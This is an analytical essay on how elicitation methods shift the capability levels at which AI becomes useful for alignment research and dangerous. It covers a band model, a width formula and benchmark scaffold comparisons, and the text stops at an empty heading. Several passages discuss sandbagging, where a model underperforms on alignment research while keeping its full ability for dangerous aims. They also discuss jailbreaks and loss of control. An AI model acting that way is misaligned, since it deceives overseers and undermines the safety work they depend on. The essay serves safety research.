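# How capability elicitation moves the thresholds at which research AI becomes useful and dangerous

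## What capability elicitation is and what the band means

Capability elicitation is the work of getting better performance out of an AI model after its initial training. It can include writing better prompts, building software that lets the model act in steps, training it further on chosen tasks, connecting it to tools or letting it compute for longer before it answers. These methods can make a large difference. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 in one software set-up and 98.6% in another, both times at maximum reasoning effort, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

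Elicitation matters to AI safety because many people in the field hope that AI systems will take over much of the research on alignment, the problem of building AI systems whose goals and behaviour stay within what people intend. A system capable enough to do that research may be nearly capable enough to cause a catastrophe, or to help someone else cause one. Elicitation can push a system towards both thresholds at once, so judging where a particular model stands requires knowing how much elicitation went into the estimate.

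The Astra case shows that a single score can hide how a model was tested. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI in unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and the AI has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. In the standard set-up of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other set-up also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories, so that the model can build on its earlier work. ARC Prize publishes both scores because the first compares models under one minimal interface, while the second measures how well a model does with the features its own developer designed for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts how press coverage, including TNW's own, missed this distinction and compared Astra's score from the richer set-up with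 an older model's score from the standard one.

Developers can be surprised too, as OpenAI's staff were that July by the low ARC-AGI-3 scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the shortfall to the set-up. With retained reasoning and condensed histories switched on, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

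### Models, scaffolds and affordances

A model is a trained neural network, made up of an architecture and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Most of the training is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on much less data, that shifts the weights towards some kind of task or behaviour, such as writing code that passes its tests or declining harmful requests. On its own, the finished model only takes in text, and often images, and produces more text in small pieces called tokens.

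A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that turns its output into a course of action. It passes the output to other programs, feeds the results back, stores notes, and may prompt the model to check its work or divide a job among several copies. An agent is a model that runs in such a loop, with a goal and some freedom to choose its next step. Tool access means access to the programs and services that the scaffold connects to the model, such as a web browser or a place to run code.

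ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third set-up, PRO-LONG, which gave it a closed environment for running its own code. Astra used it to write new tools for each game. In a maze patrolled by guards, it started with a route-finding program, added one for combat and one to predict the patrols, and then checked its predictions against what the guards did. ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, which seems right, and leaves open how much each contributed.

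Inference compute is the computation a model uses when it runs rather than during training. A user can increase it by letting the model reason longer, collecting many attempts and keeping the best, or running many copies at once. The effort setting in the Astra example is one way to adjust it.

The broadest term is affordances, from *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, a 2023 paper by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues from the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research. Affordances are the resources and opportunities for influencing the world that a system has in its surroundings, such as tools and an internet connection. The paper also counts how widely a system has spread, whether it learns while acting on the world, and the guardrails that restrain it. A thief who copies a model's weights therefore changes its affordances a great deal without altering the weights.

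Sharkey and colleagues argue for examining AI systems rather than models. A system includes the model's weights, the standing instructions in the prompt, the databases it looks things up in, and the prompts that chain several models together. In one of their examples, a model has no ability to attack computer networks, but it may learn how and become dangerous if the manual for an attack tool is added to its standing instructions. This changes the system's abilities without any retraining, and the change is large enough that an earlier test of the model may no longer apply.

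### Present, reachable and absolute capability

Once affordances enter the picture, "what can this system do?" has more than one answer. Sharkey and colleagues give the answers separate names.

Contextual, or present, capabilities are what the system could do right now with the affordances it has. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do after obtaining further affordances. In their example, a chatbot cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web to find a calculator, so adding them is a reachable capability. Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do under any hypothetical set of affordances, whether or not it has a way to get them. A trained chatbot in cold storage has the absolute capability to hold a conversation, but no present or reachable capability to do so until somebody loads and runs it.

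These quantities can move separately. While a developer trains a language model on a fixed collection of text, the model can do almost nothing except predict the next batch, so its present and reachable capabilities stay small, though its absolute capabilities may be growing fast. Connecting the same model to the internet sharply increases its present and reachable capabilities without changing its absolute capabilities.

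Sharkey and colleagues also distinguish capability from propensity, a system's tendency to do one thing rather than another. A chatbot that refuses to write something harmful has shown a propensity. If a user can then trick it into writing the same thing, which is called a "jailbreak", it had the capability all along. A refusal during a test is therefore poor evidence that a system lacks an ability.

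The paper counts the prompts that hold a scaffold together as part of the system, but it also lists scaffolding among the things that determine a system's affordances. Adding a scaffold leaves absolute capability unchanged if the scaffold is an affordance, but if it is part of the system, adding one makes a different system, perhaps with different absolute capabilities. Which choice a tester makes hardly matters in practice, provided the tester names the scaffold.

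More importantly, "reachable" describes what the system could get to from its current position, not what an outsider could do to the system. A chatbot that finds a calculator on the web is using a reachable capability, but a user who builds a calculator into the chatbot is doing elicitation, even though the answer to the sum is the same. Fine-tuning goes further because it changes the weights, and with them the absolute capabilities. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what someone else, or the model itself, could achieve with it. It includes all of these routes, so it is wider than the distance between present and reachable capability.

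Testers can shrink this gap but have no general way to prove that they have closed it, because a test result shows only that a system can do at least that much. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capabilities within their current paradigm.

### The band between useful and dangerous

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes these essays in a personal capacity, explains why there might be a stretch of AI progress worth aiming for. He starts with a deliberately simple picture in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (March 2025), putting the power of AI systems on one rough scale that counts both their abilities and the affordances people give them. Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, which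 ends at the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety research extends the range, for instance by shaping an AI's motives better or by leaving it fewer ways to do damage.

His next essay, *AI for AI safety*, adds the idea of a sweet spot, a zone of capability in which AI systems can do a great deal to make AI development safer but cannot yet disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place. The lower edge of the band is the usefulness threshold, where a system substantially speeds up alignment research. The upper edge is the danger threshold, where a system could cause or enable a catastrophe despite the safeguards around it. The band differs slightly from Carlsmith's sweet spot. He includes every kind of help with safety, such as better risk assessment and coordination, and he is mainly worried about loss of control,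 where AI systems themselves seize power. The danger threshold here also covers people who use AI to cause a catastrophe.

Below the band, AI may save researchers some time, but humans set the pace, and Carlsmith thinks they are too few and too slow if AI progress speeds up. In his worst scenarios, AI labour accelerates the development of more capable AI while safety work still has to wait for people. Above the band, a system could do serious harm if it or someone with access to it tried, and safety comes to depend on the motives of the system and its users. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes nearly the same two edges from a developer's point of view. Past some level of capability, control (keeping an AI from doing harm even if it tries) stops being feasible, and people may have to hand the work over to AIs they have good reason to trust. The post advises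 doing so only slightly above the minimum capability needed to automate safety research, implementation and strategy.

How high the lower edge of the band sits depends on how much help counts as substantial. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sets the bar high, at AI that safely does all the cognitive work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a phrase he takes from Jan Leike. He grants that weaker systems can also be useful, for example by producing evidence that a danger is real. If a developer counts that kind of help as substantial, its model will enter the band much earlier.

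The band may not exist, because systems could become dangerous before they become useful. Carlsmith expects them to become useful first. He thinks an AI able to cause a loss of control could also do alignment research at the top human level, partly because a rogue AI would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself. He concludes that somebody will probably have AIs that could do the research for at least some period before any loss of control.

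The argument is plausible, but it relies on an expectation that the relevant skills rise together, which has to be tested by measurement. Also, an AI that will eventually need to solve alignment need not be able to do so when it seizes power. The argument doesn't cover misuse either, because an AI can help a small group build a weapon without any talent for alignment research.

Carlsmith notes that capability has many dimensions and that the single scale is a convenience. With more dimensions, the task becomes staying out of the unsafe regions of a large space. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he warns that a one-dimensional idea of "AI capability" will mislead people, since systems that are narrower, less agentic or more short-term in their goals might deliver many of the benefits of more dangerous ones. He also guesses that the trade-offs will be worse than advocates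 of such systems hope. Two models with the same overall score can therefore fall on different sides of an edge of the band. For example, one might be superb at running machine-learning experiments and poor at breaking into networks, while the other has those strengths reversed.

His other caveat is that safety and elicitation are separate problems, which the simple picture treats as one. Safety means that the AI does not go rogue, and elicitation means that people get the good work it is capable of. A developer can succeed at one and fail at the other. Most of Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research is about cases where AIs are capable of the research but people fail to elicit it safely. Some of the causes he lists are mundane. Alignment is a young field with few worked examples to train on and few experts to give feedback, and AIs tend to be much better at tasks that developers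 have specifically worked on, for example by building the right scaffold or fixing problems in training. Other causes are deeper. People may be unable to judge whether a piece of alignment research is any good, especially when no experiment can settle it, and then they cannot train or steer an AI towards better work. An AI with hostile aims might also hold back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

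The two problems affect each other. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith notes that eliciting the main benefits of advanced AI requires it to be safe across a wider range of affordances. For example, an AI that runs its own experiments needs access to computers, which it could also use to misbehave. On the other hand, once safety is secure, people often have more room to fail at elicitation and try again, because a team can learn from a disappointing research assistant in a way that it can't from a loss of control.

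### Why a threshold for a bare model is incomplete

If a developer tests a model in a plain chat window and announces that it falls short of the danger threshold, the claim covers only that setup. The same weights in a good scaffold, with the ability to run code and a week of computing time, make up a different system, which may be above the threshold. Usefulness also depends on the setup. In the chat window, the model may suggest sensible ideas for an alignment experiment that a researcher then has to carry out. In the scaffold, it may do the researcher's job itself by running the experiment, noticing that the result looks odd, finding the bug and running it again.

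Better elicitation therefore lowers the level of underlying model at which research AI becomes useful and the level at which it becomes dangerous, though not necessarily by the same amount. The size of each shift depends on the tasks and the kind of help. Safeguards raise the danger threshold, since a system that could do great harm without them may be manageable behind strong ones. A complete statement of a threshold has to specify the set-up as well as the model.

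People also use "threshold" to mean either a level of underlying capability or a level of elicited performance. *Min-Handoff AI*, a term in the *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, is a threshold on underlying capability. A model counts if its general abilities would be enough for people to hand over AI research and safety work to it after further elicitation, alignment and some narrow improvements. It can meet this definition before anyone has got useful work out of it. Such a definition helps people decide when to start preparing, but the lower edge of the band depends on elicited performance, because an alignment team can't do research with abilities it hasn't managed to elicit.

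At the upper edge, unelicited ability counts in full, because someone other than the developer may elicit it. A user might find a better prompt, a thief might fine-tune stolen weights, or the model itself might perform better outside the test than in it. A developer that elicits poorly and takes the result as its model's full ability will underestimate both usefulness and danger. It will then miss research that could have been done, and it will believe that its model is still inside the band after the model has left it.

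## How to state each threshold with an elicitation effort attached

The two edges of the band depend on what different people can get out of the same model. Calculating how their efforts combine requires a scale that can compare elicitation with underlying capability. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) measures the benefit of an enhancement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to match it. An enhancement with a gain of 5x makes a model perform, on the tasks in question, like an unenhanced model trained with five times the compute.

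Take a model's base capability, B, to be the training compute behind it, assuming equally good data and algorithms. Let r be the research gain, which is what the developer's elicitation adds on alignment research tasks. Let U be the usefulness level, the training compute at which an unenhanced model would substantially speed up that research. The model is useful when

B × r ≥ U

The danger level, D, is the training compute at which an unenhanced model could cause or enable a catastrophe despite the safeguards around it. The gain that matters here is a, the largest gain that any actor with access can get on dangerous tasks. That actor may be the developer, an outsider or the model itself. The model is dangerous when

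B × a ≥ D

Dividing by the gains puts both edges on the scale of base capability. The model becomes useful at U/r and dangerous at D/a. The width of the band, as the ratio of the upper edge to the lower, is therefore

width = (D / U) × (r / a)

The ratio D/U depends on how much more capability a catastrophe takes than useful research does. The ratio r/a compares the developer's skill at eliciting research with the best anyone can do at eliciting harm. If the width is 1 or less, there is no band, because the model is already dangerous by the time it becomes useful.

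### An invented example

Suppose a model without elicitation needs 100 units of training compute to be useful and 1,000 to be dangerous. These figures, and all the gains below, are made up. The band between these thresholds is 10x wide, and a model trained with 300 units is well inside it.

Now suppose a better scaffold gives everyone a 5x gain on every task. Models then become useful at 20 units and dangerous at 200. The band is still 10x wide, but the 300-unit model now performs like one trained with 1,500 units, which puts it above the band. The statement that it lies within the band was correct before the new scaffold and is false now, even though nobody retrained the model.

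If the developer's research gain stays at 5x but an adversary gets 20x on dangerous tasks, the model still becomes useful at 20 units but now becomes dangerous at 50, so the width falls to 2.5x. If the developer's testers also get only 5x on dangerous tasks, they will find that a 60-unit model performs like a 300-unit model, far below the danger level of 1,000. With the adversary's 20x gain, the same model performs like a 1,200-unit model.

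| Research gain | Largest dangerous gain | Useful from | Dangerous from | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 1x | 100 | 1,000 | 10x |
| 5x | 5x | 20 | 200 | 10x |
| 5x | 20x | 20 | 50 | 2.5x |
| 2x | 20x | 50 | 50 | 1x (no band) |
| 10x | 20x | 10 | 50 | 5x |

An elicitation technique that improves useful and dangerous capabilities equally moves both thresholds closer to the models a developer already has, but it doesn't widen the band between them. This is a problem for a developer that hopes to use elicitation to reach a safer position.

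A developer that is bad at eliciting research help also narrows the band. If an adversary gets 20x from elicitation, a developer that gets only 2x on research has no band, while one that gets 10x has a band 5x wide. Poor research elicitation is therefore a safety problem as well as a waste, because the developer has to train a more powerful model to get the same help.

Better research elicitation widens the band only if the largest dangerous gain does not rise with it, which depends partly on the technique. Davidson and colleagues note that agent scaffolds improve skills useful for almost any task, such as planning and error correction, while teaching a model to use a calculator helps only with arithmetic. Suppose the developer doubles its research gain from 5x to 10x with a general-purpose scaffold. While the scaffold stays in-house, the adversary's 20x is still the largest dangerous gain,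 and the width doubles to 5x. If the scaffold leaks and doubles the adversary's gain to 40x, the width returns to 2.5x, with both edges at half their original positions.

The width also determines how long the band lasts. If the base capability of the newest models grew tenfold a year, a 10x band would last a year and a 2.5x band a little under five months.

### The people behind each gain

Google accepts a version of this asymmetry in a note to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's protocol for severe risks. Google's evaluations have to be conservative because other actors may put significantly more effort into eliciting a model's capabilities than Google puts into assessing the model's risks. The note makes an exception for machine-learning research and development, where Google doesn't expect other groups to put in significantly more effort than it does. For that work,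 Google may also use its own progress at speeding it up to judge how near a model is to the danger level.

The exception seems reasonable while only Google holds the weights and its risk assessors see the best results its researchers get. It also applies to automated AI research, the danger for which elicitation widens the band least. Automated AI research draws on many of the same skills as alignment research, and the same company does the elicitation for both. The research gain and the dangerous gain will therefore tend to be close, which leaves the width at roughly D/U however good the company's scaffolds become.

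In misuse, an outsider is more likely to get the largest gain from elicitation, while in loss of control it may be the model itself. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats the two cases separately. A red team can stand in for people who might modify a model or build software around it, but a developer also has to allow for a model that behaves worse in real use than in testing, for example because it was sandbagging. The same ideas apply to extracting safety work from powerful agents, according to the post.

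A sandbagging model could therefore narrow the band from both sides by doing sloppy alignment research, which lowers the developer's research gain, while keeping its full ability for tasks it pursues on its own. If it held the developer to 2x on research but could reach 20x on a dangerous task it pursued on its own, the developer would be in the row of the table with no band.

### How developers word their danger thresholds

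A danger threshold is incomplete without a specified actor, because the danger edge is D/a. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the model evaluation organisation METR, lists what AI companies' safety policies have in common, including an intention to run evaluations that do not underestimate a model's full capabilities. Tests can't establish a model's full capabilities, so a policy also has to specify whose elicitation effort its tests are meant to represent.

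Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* defines its thresholds for weaponisation by how much uplift a model provides towards carrying out a threat scenario. Uplift depends on who is using the model, so this definition also needs to specify an actor.

OpenAI came closer to stating an elicitation effort when it announced that GPT-6 Astra had met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that meeting the threshold means the model can, "with the right tools and access", find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. This wording makes tools and access part of the threshold, but it doesn't specify which tools are needed, who would have to build them or how much that would cost.

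*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities in language models, gives the clearest description of an actor. Its assumed adversary is scientifically literate but has no expertise in the relevant field and no laboratory. This person can query the model repeatedly through a commercial interface, hold long conversations with it and give it extra material. A result for this adversary can't show where the model becomes dangerous in the hands of an expert with stolen weights, who could also fine-tune it. But a reader can see exactly which gain the test covers and judge whether anyone more capable is likely to get access.

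*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies on whether they justify their elicitation as a match for the efforts of likely threat actors. One company scored 75% with a framework that calls for fine-tuning, scaffolding and tools, and for scaling elicitation resources up to what the relevant actors would have. The graders also wanted the company to state what resources it assumed those actors have, and to give details such as the computing power used for fine-tuning. These requests are sensible because without that information an outsider can't tell a 5x assumption from a 20x one.

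A usable pair of statements, with invented details, might be "With the developer's current research scaffold and up to a million tokens per task, the model completes alignment experiments that take a specialist a week" and "Five skilled engineers with the stolen weights, a million dollars of computing power and six months could not get the model to break into well-defended networks." Each statement also needs a date, because elicitation methods improve. Redwood Research points out that models with openly released weights might become much more dangerous as scaffolding and training methods advance, even though the weights stay the same.

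### Why a limit on base capability is not enough

It would be simpler to set both thresholds on base capability and leave out the gains from elicitation. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed something close to this for the industry. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* separates pretraining a model from later eliciting what it can do. It proposes tracking pretraining by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token of text it has not seen, where lower is better. On OpenAI's main dataset, log perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began producing what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. He suggests common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they can better understand and monitor their models.

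A cap on base capability is right only if it assumes the right gain. In the invented example, a cap of 200 units is correct if the largest dangerous gain is 5x, but four times too high if it is 20x. Pachocki acknowledges this difficulty when he says that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in text before answering, greatly increases capability without improving perplexity at all.

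OpenAI's published scores show how much this can hide. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, though they were released almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from work after pretraining, including the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception. OpenAI may not have corrected the scores for a change in how its models split text into tokens, and it tests on a small amount of unseen data. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but says it is possible.

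If his reading is even roughly right, a perplexity limit that OpenAI set in 2023 just below GPT-4's score would have stopped GPT-4's successor from improving in pretraining but allowed most of the progress that actually happened. This is a good reason to pair such a limit with tests of elicited performance. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published eight days after Pachocki's proposal, recommends using perplexity alongside other evaluations. It also envisages limits that change as confidence in safety techniques grows. Better safeguards would raise D in the formula.

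### Where the formula stops working

Both gains should be measured from the same starting point. Davidson and colleagues warn that comparing an agent with a bare model makes little sense on tasks that no bare model could do, such as running code, and suggest that comparing two agent designs is more promising. The "unenhanced" model in the formula is therefore better understood as a model in some simple, standard scaffold. A developer will get the wrong width if it measures its research gain against a chat window and its red team's gain against a good agent scaffold. Suppose the agent scaffold gives a 5x gain on both kinds of task and the red team adds another 4x. Entering 5x for research and 4x for the red team gives a width of 12.5x. If the red team's two gains multiply, its gain over the chat window is 20x and the true width is 2.5x.

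That calculation assumes that gains multiply, and often they won't. Davidson and colleagues suspect that stacking several enhancements on one task gives much less than the product of their separate gains, but they could not check because few studies report both the separate and combined gains. Multiplying is a cautious guess for dangerous tasks but an optimistic one for research. A developer that multiplies for both may get a plausible width only because the two errors cancel out.

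Gains also differ between tasks. By the same paper's estimates, fine-tuning the PaLM language model on carefully cleaned scientific papers was worth more than a 67-fold increase in training compute on two hard benchmarks and less than a ninefold increase on two easier ones. A developer therefore can't assume that a gain measured on a coding benchmark will be the same for alignment research, let alone biology.

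Elicitation gains also depend on model size, and larger models often gain more. If a developer measures gains of 5x on a 60-unit model in the middle of the band, the research gain may be only 4x at the lower edge and the dangerous gain 6x at the upper edge. The band then runs from 25 to about 167 units, so it is less than 7x wide instead of the 10x the developer calculated.

A single scale obscures the fact that each way of causing a catastrophe has its own danger level and its own largest gain. The lowest of the resulting edges is the one that counts, and it may not belong to the danger with the lowest level. If cyberattacks become dangerous at 1,000 units and attackers can get a 5x gain, the edge is at 200. If biological weapons become dangerous at 2,000 units but a skilled group can get 40x, the edge is at 50. A developer should therefore calculate the edge separately for each danger.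 A safety margin then lowers the edge further and reduces the width by the same factor.

Finally, nobody knows U or D precisely. If a developer's estimates of both could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, a calculated width of 10x could be anything from about 1.1x to 90x. A calculated width of 2.5x could be as low as 0.3x, in which case there is no band. The developer can narrow down the usefulness level by giving the model real alignment work and measuring how much faster the work goes. It can't find the danger level by waiting for a catastrophe, so most of the remaining uncertainty will be about D.

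## Measuring what scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning add

The width formula uses two measured gains, r for research tasks and a for dangerous ones. To measure either gain, evaluators run one model on one set of tasks with and without an enhancement, then compare the scores. The hard parts are keeping everything else fixed and working out how much of the difference is noise.

### Running the comparison

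The tester first picks one exact version of the model and a set of held-out tasks, which nobody used while building or tuning the enhancement. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds on medical tasks, also holds fixed the task environments, the software that serves the model, the length of text the model can take in, the time limit and the random seeds. Prompts, tool formats and retry rules are part of the scaffold, so they change with it. The tester also has to control the token budget, because extra tokens alone can raise a score.

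The tester then changes one enhancement at a time before testing them together. Fine-tuning can't simply replace a scaffold. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports that models trained to do unaided what models of the same size did with a scaffold still performed worse. Larger models, longer chains of reasoning and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. A team that tries only fine-tuning may therefore miss part of what a scaffold would add.

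Agents also give different results under identical conditions. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models on 15 shop customer-service tasks with four scaffolds. Changing only the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 27 percentage points, or four tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 73% on one run and 87% on a rerun with the same settings, a difference of two tasks.

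A gain therefore needs an interval. A common way to get one is the bootstrap, which draws a new set of tasks at random from the original set, allowing repeats, recalculates the gain, and does this thousands of times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. Each draw should include every attempt at a chosen task, since attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, and should use the same tasks for both conditions. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) drew 5,000 samples this way for the scaffold comparison described below.

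### Converting points into training compute

Ten points on a biology test and ten points on a coding test may represent very different amounts of progress. The compute-equivalent gain puts them on one scale, and Davidson and colleagues calculate it in four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score of the same model with the enhancement.
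3. Estimate C′, the training compute an unenhanced model would need to match the enhanced score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The third step takes the most work because it requires scores from other models. The simplest approach is to find a larger unenhanced model that the smaller enhanced one beats. In one case, a 6-billion-parameter model produced 100 answers to each maths problem, and a second model, trained to judge solutions, picked the best. Together they beat a 175-billion-parameter model without this help. The larger model took about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training compute.

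A tester who wants a figure instead of a bound can assume that the score rises by the same number of points each time training compute multiplies by a given factor. If k times the compute adds d points, and the enhancement adds g points, then

compute-equivalent gain = k^(g/d)

On a maths benchmark, 200 times the compute raised the score from 52% to 72%. Training the judging model on feedback about each step of a solution, rather than only the final answer, added 8 percentage points. Interpolating on a log scale, that is the same gain as using about 8 times the compute (200^(8/20)).

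The conversion also widens the interval. If a tester measured those 8 points with an interval from 2 to 14 points, the interval on the compute-equivalent gain would run from 1.7x to 41x. That range is wide enough to put a model on either side of a danger threshold, so a developer should use the whole interval in the formula.

The same equation applies when enhancements overlap. Suppose tenfold compute adds 20 points, a scaffold adds 15, fine-tuning adds 10, and the scaffold and fine-tuning together add 18. Separately, the scaffold is equivalent to 5.6x compute and fine-tuning to 3.2x, which multiply to 18x. Together, they are equivalent to only 7.9x.

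The equation breaks down outside the range of the model scores used in it. On a question-answering benchmark, Davidson and colleagues had two models that scored 15 points apart and an enhancement that raised the score by 39 points. This gave a gain of 10^(39/15), or about 400x, which they call very uncertain. For fine-tuning plus majority voting on a hard maths benchmark, the same method gives 1.2 million, and they suspect that the assumption of steady growth is wrong. When the enhanced score is higher than that of any unenhanced model, a tester can honestly report only a lower bound. Since gains also depend on model size, the tester should state the size at which the gain was measured, or treat the gain as a function of training compute, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) does.

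### The survey behind the unit

Davidson and colleagues introduced the unit in a survey of five types of enhancement: tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Most of the enhancements improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the original training compute. The cost of running the model varied much more, from no increase to about 200 times the original cost for the method that picked the best of 100 answers.

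Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools, gained more than 20x on factual, mathematical and date questions. It gained almost nothing on translation, even though one of its tools was a translator.

Davidson and colleagues' review took its scores from other papers, whose authors had reason to choose benchmarks that made their methods look good, and ran no new experiments. Some of the larger models used for comparison had also received too little training for their size, which makes the enhancements look better than they were. The gain from step-by-step reasoning was much smaller when the team recalculated it with a different family of models. The review's figures support the claim that low-compute additions can improve a model as much as a large increase in training compute, but a developer shouldn't copy any one of them into a safety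 case. Developers now also train their models to reason step by step and use tools before release, so adding these to a current model would probably gain less than it did in 2023.

### METR's experiment with GPT-4

METR, formerly ARC Evals, measured such gains directly in 2024 on 195 held-out tasks, mostly programming, computer administration and research questions. It first tested GPT-4 as it stood after pretraining, in a simple scaffold that could run code, and the model completed 5% of the tasks, give or take 2 percentage points. OpenAI's June 2023 release of GPT-4, which had gone through post-training, completed 30% in the same scaffold, give or take 6 points.

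METR then tried to improve the released model's performance. It added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning, and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

METR found that OpenAI's post-training improved performance about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5. On those figures, OpenAI's post-training was roughly equivalent to a 10x increase in training compute and METR's scaffolds to a 2x increase, though the scaffolds may have added nothing. The compute estimate is an outside guess, so these figures are only useful as orders of magnitude.

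METR read the result as some evidence that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. It still expected substantial room for further gains, because it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service and few of the tasks resembled dangerous ones, which OpenAI's training may have neglected. However, METR had spent only a day or two prompting the raw model, so the 5% was probably too low.

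### Scaffold comparisons in 2026

Scaffolds still matter for newer models. Starace, an independent researcher, published a plan before comparing three scaffolds across five models on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. Each model attempted each of 139 questions three times in each scaffold. In ReAct, a model alternates between thinking and acting. In planner–actor–rater, one copy of the model plans, another acts and a third reviews the work. In planner–executor, the model writes a full plan and then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

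These are the scores on the harder of the two levels tested, leaving out attempts that ended in a particular software error:

| Model | ReAct | Planner–actor–rater | Planner–executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

Opus has the largest gap, at 28 points (interval 21 to 36). Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. This held for the Claude models on the easier level, but on the harder level Opus was the most sensitive of the five to its scaffold.

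The 28-point gap for Opus excludes attempts that hit a software error, which affected only the Claude models, mostly in the planning scaffolds. If those attempts count as failures, the gap falls to 14 points. Starace prefers the higher figure. But the error arose in runs where the software had already cleared earlier web requests from the model's history. If these were long runs on hard questions, excluding them makes the planning scaffolds look better than they are. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

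The ReAct scaffold also had a different web tool and no text editor. The two planning scaffolds shared the same tools, so comparing them isolates the effect of structure. The difference was 1 point for Opus, well within the noise, but 26 points for Haiku in favour of planner–actor–rater and 11 points for Gemini in favour of planner–executor. Most of Opus's gain could therefore have come from its tools. Starace also switched off the models' reasoning modes to save money, so none of the scores reflects a model's best performance.

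The study doesn't report the models' training compute, so we can't calculate a compute-equivalent gain, but comparing the models gives a rougher measure. Sonnet scored 74% in planner–actor–rater, while the more capable Opus scored 56% in ReAct. On these tasks, a better scaffold and tool set raised scores more than switching from Sonnet to Opus.

The gap is larger still in the ARC-AGI-3 results from September. GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard set-up, at maximum reasoning effort, and 99.9% in the richer one, at high effort. In the standard set-up it scored only 54.8% at high effort, so the gap between set-ups was 45 points at that level and 36 at maximum effort. TNW points out that with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in the richer set-up, 34 points above its maximum-effort score in the standard one. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000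 against $26,000.

A score of 99.9% is practically the ceiling, so testing a larger model could not show how much extra compute the richer set-up is worth. The richer set-up also both retains reasoning and condenses histories. OpenAI had made both changes for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, but reported scores only for the two together. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products, so a tester who measured Astra in the standard set-up would underestimate what ordinary customers already have.

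Differences like these also appear on coding tests. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

But *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that adding search trees, separate planners or teams of workers to a plain coding agent brought little benefit and often hurt performance. It tested agents on machine-learning engineering, which is close to the work an alignment team would want from them. The researchers suspect that post-training now teaches models the skills that scaffolds used to supply. If so, a developer may get larger research gains from further training than from an elaborate scaffold, and most of r may already be in the released model.

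### Test conditions and published results

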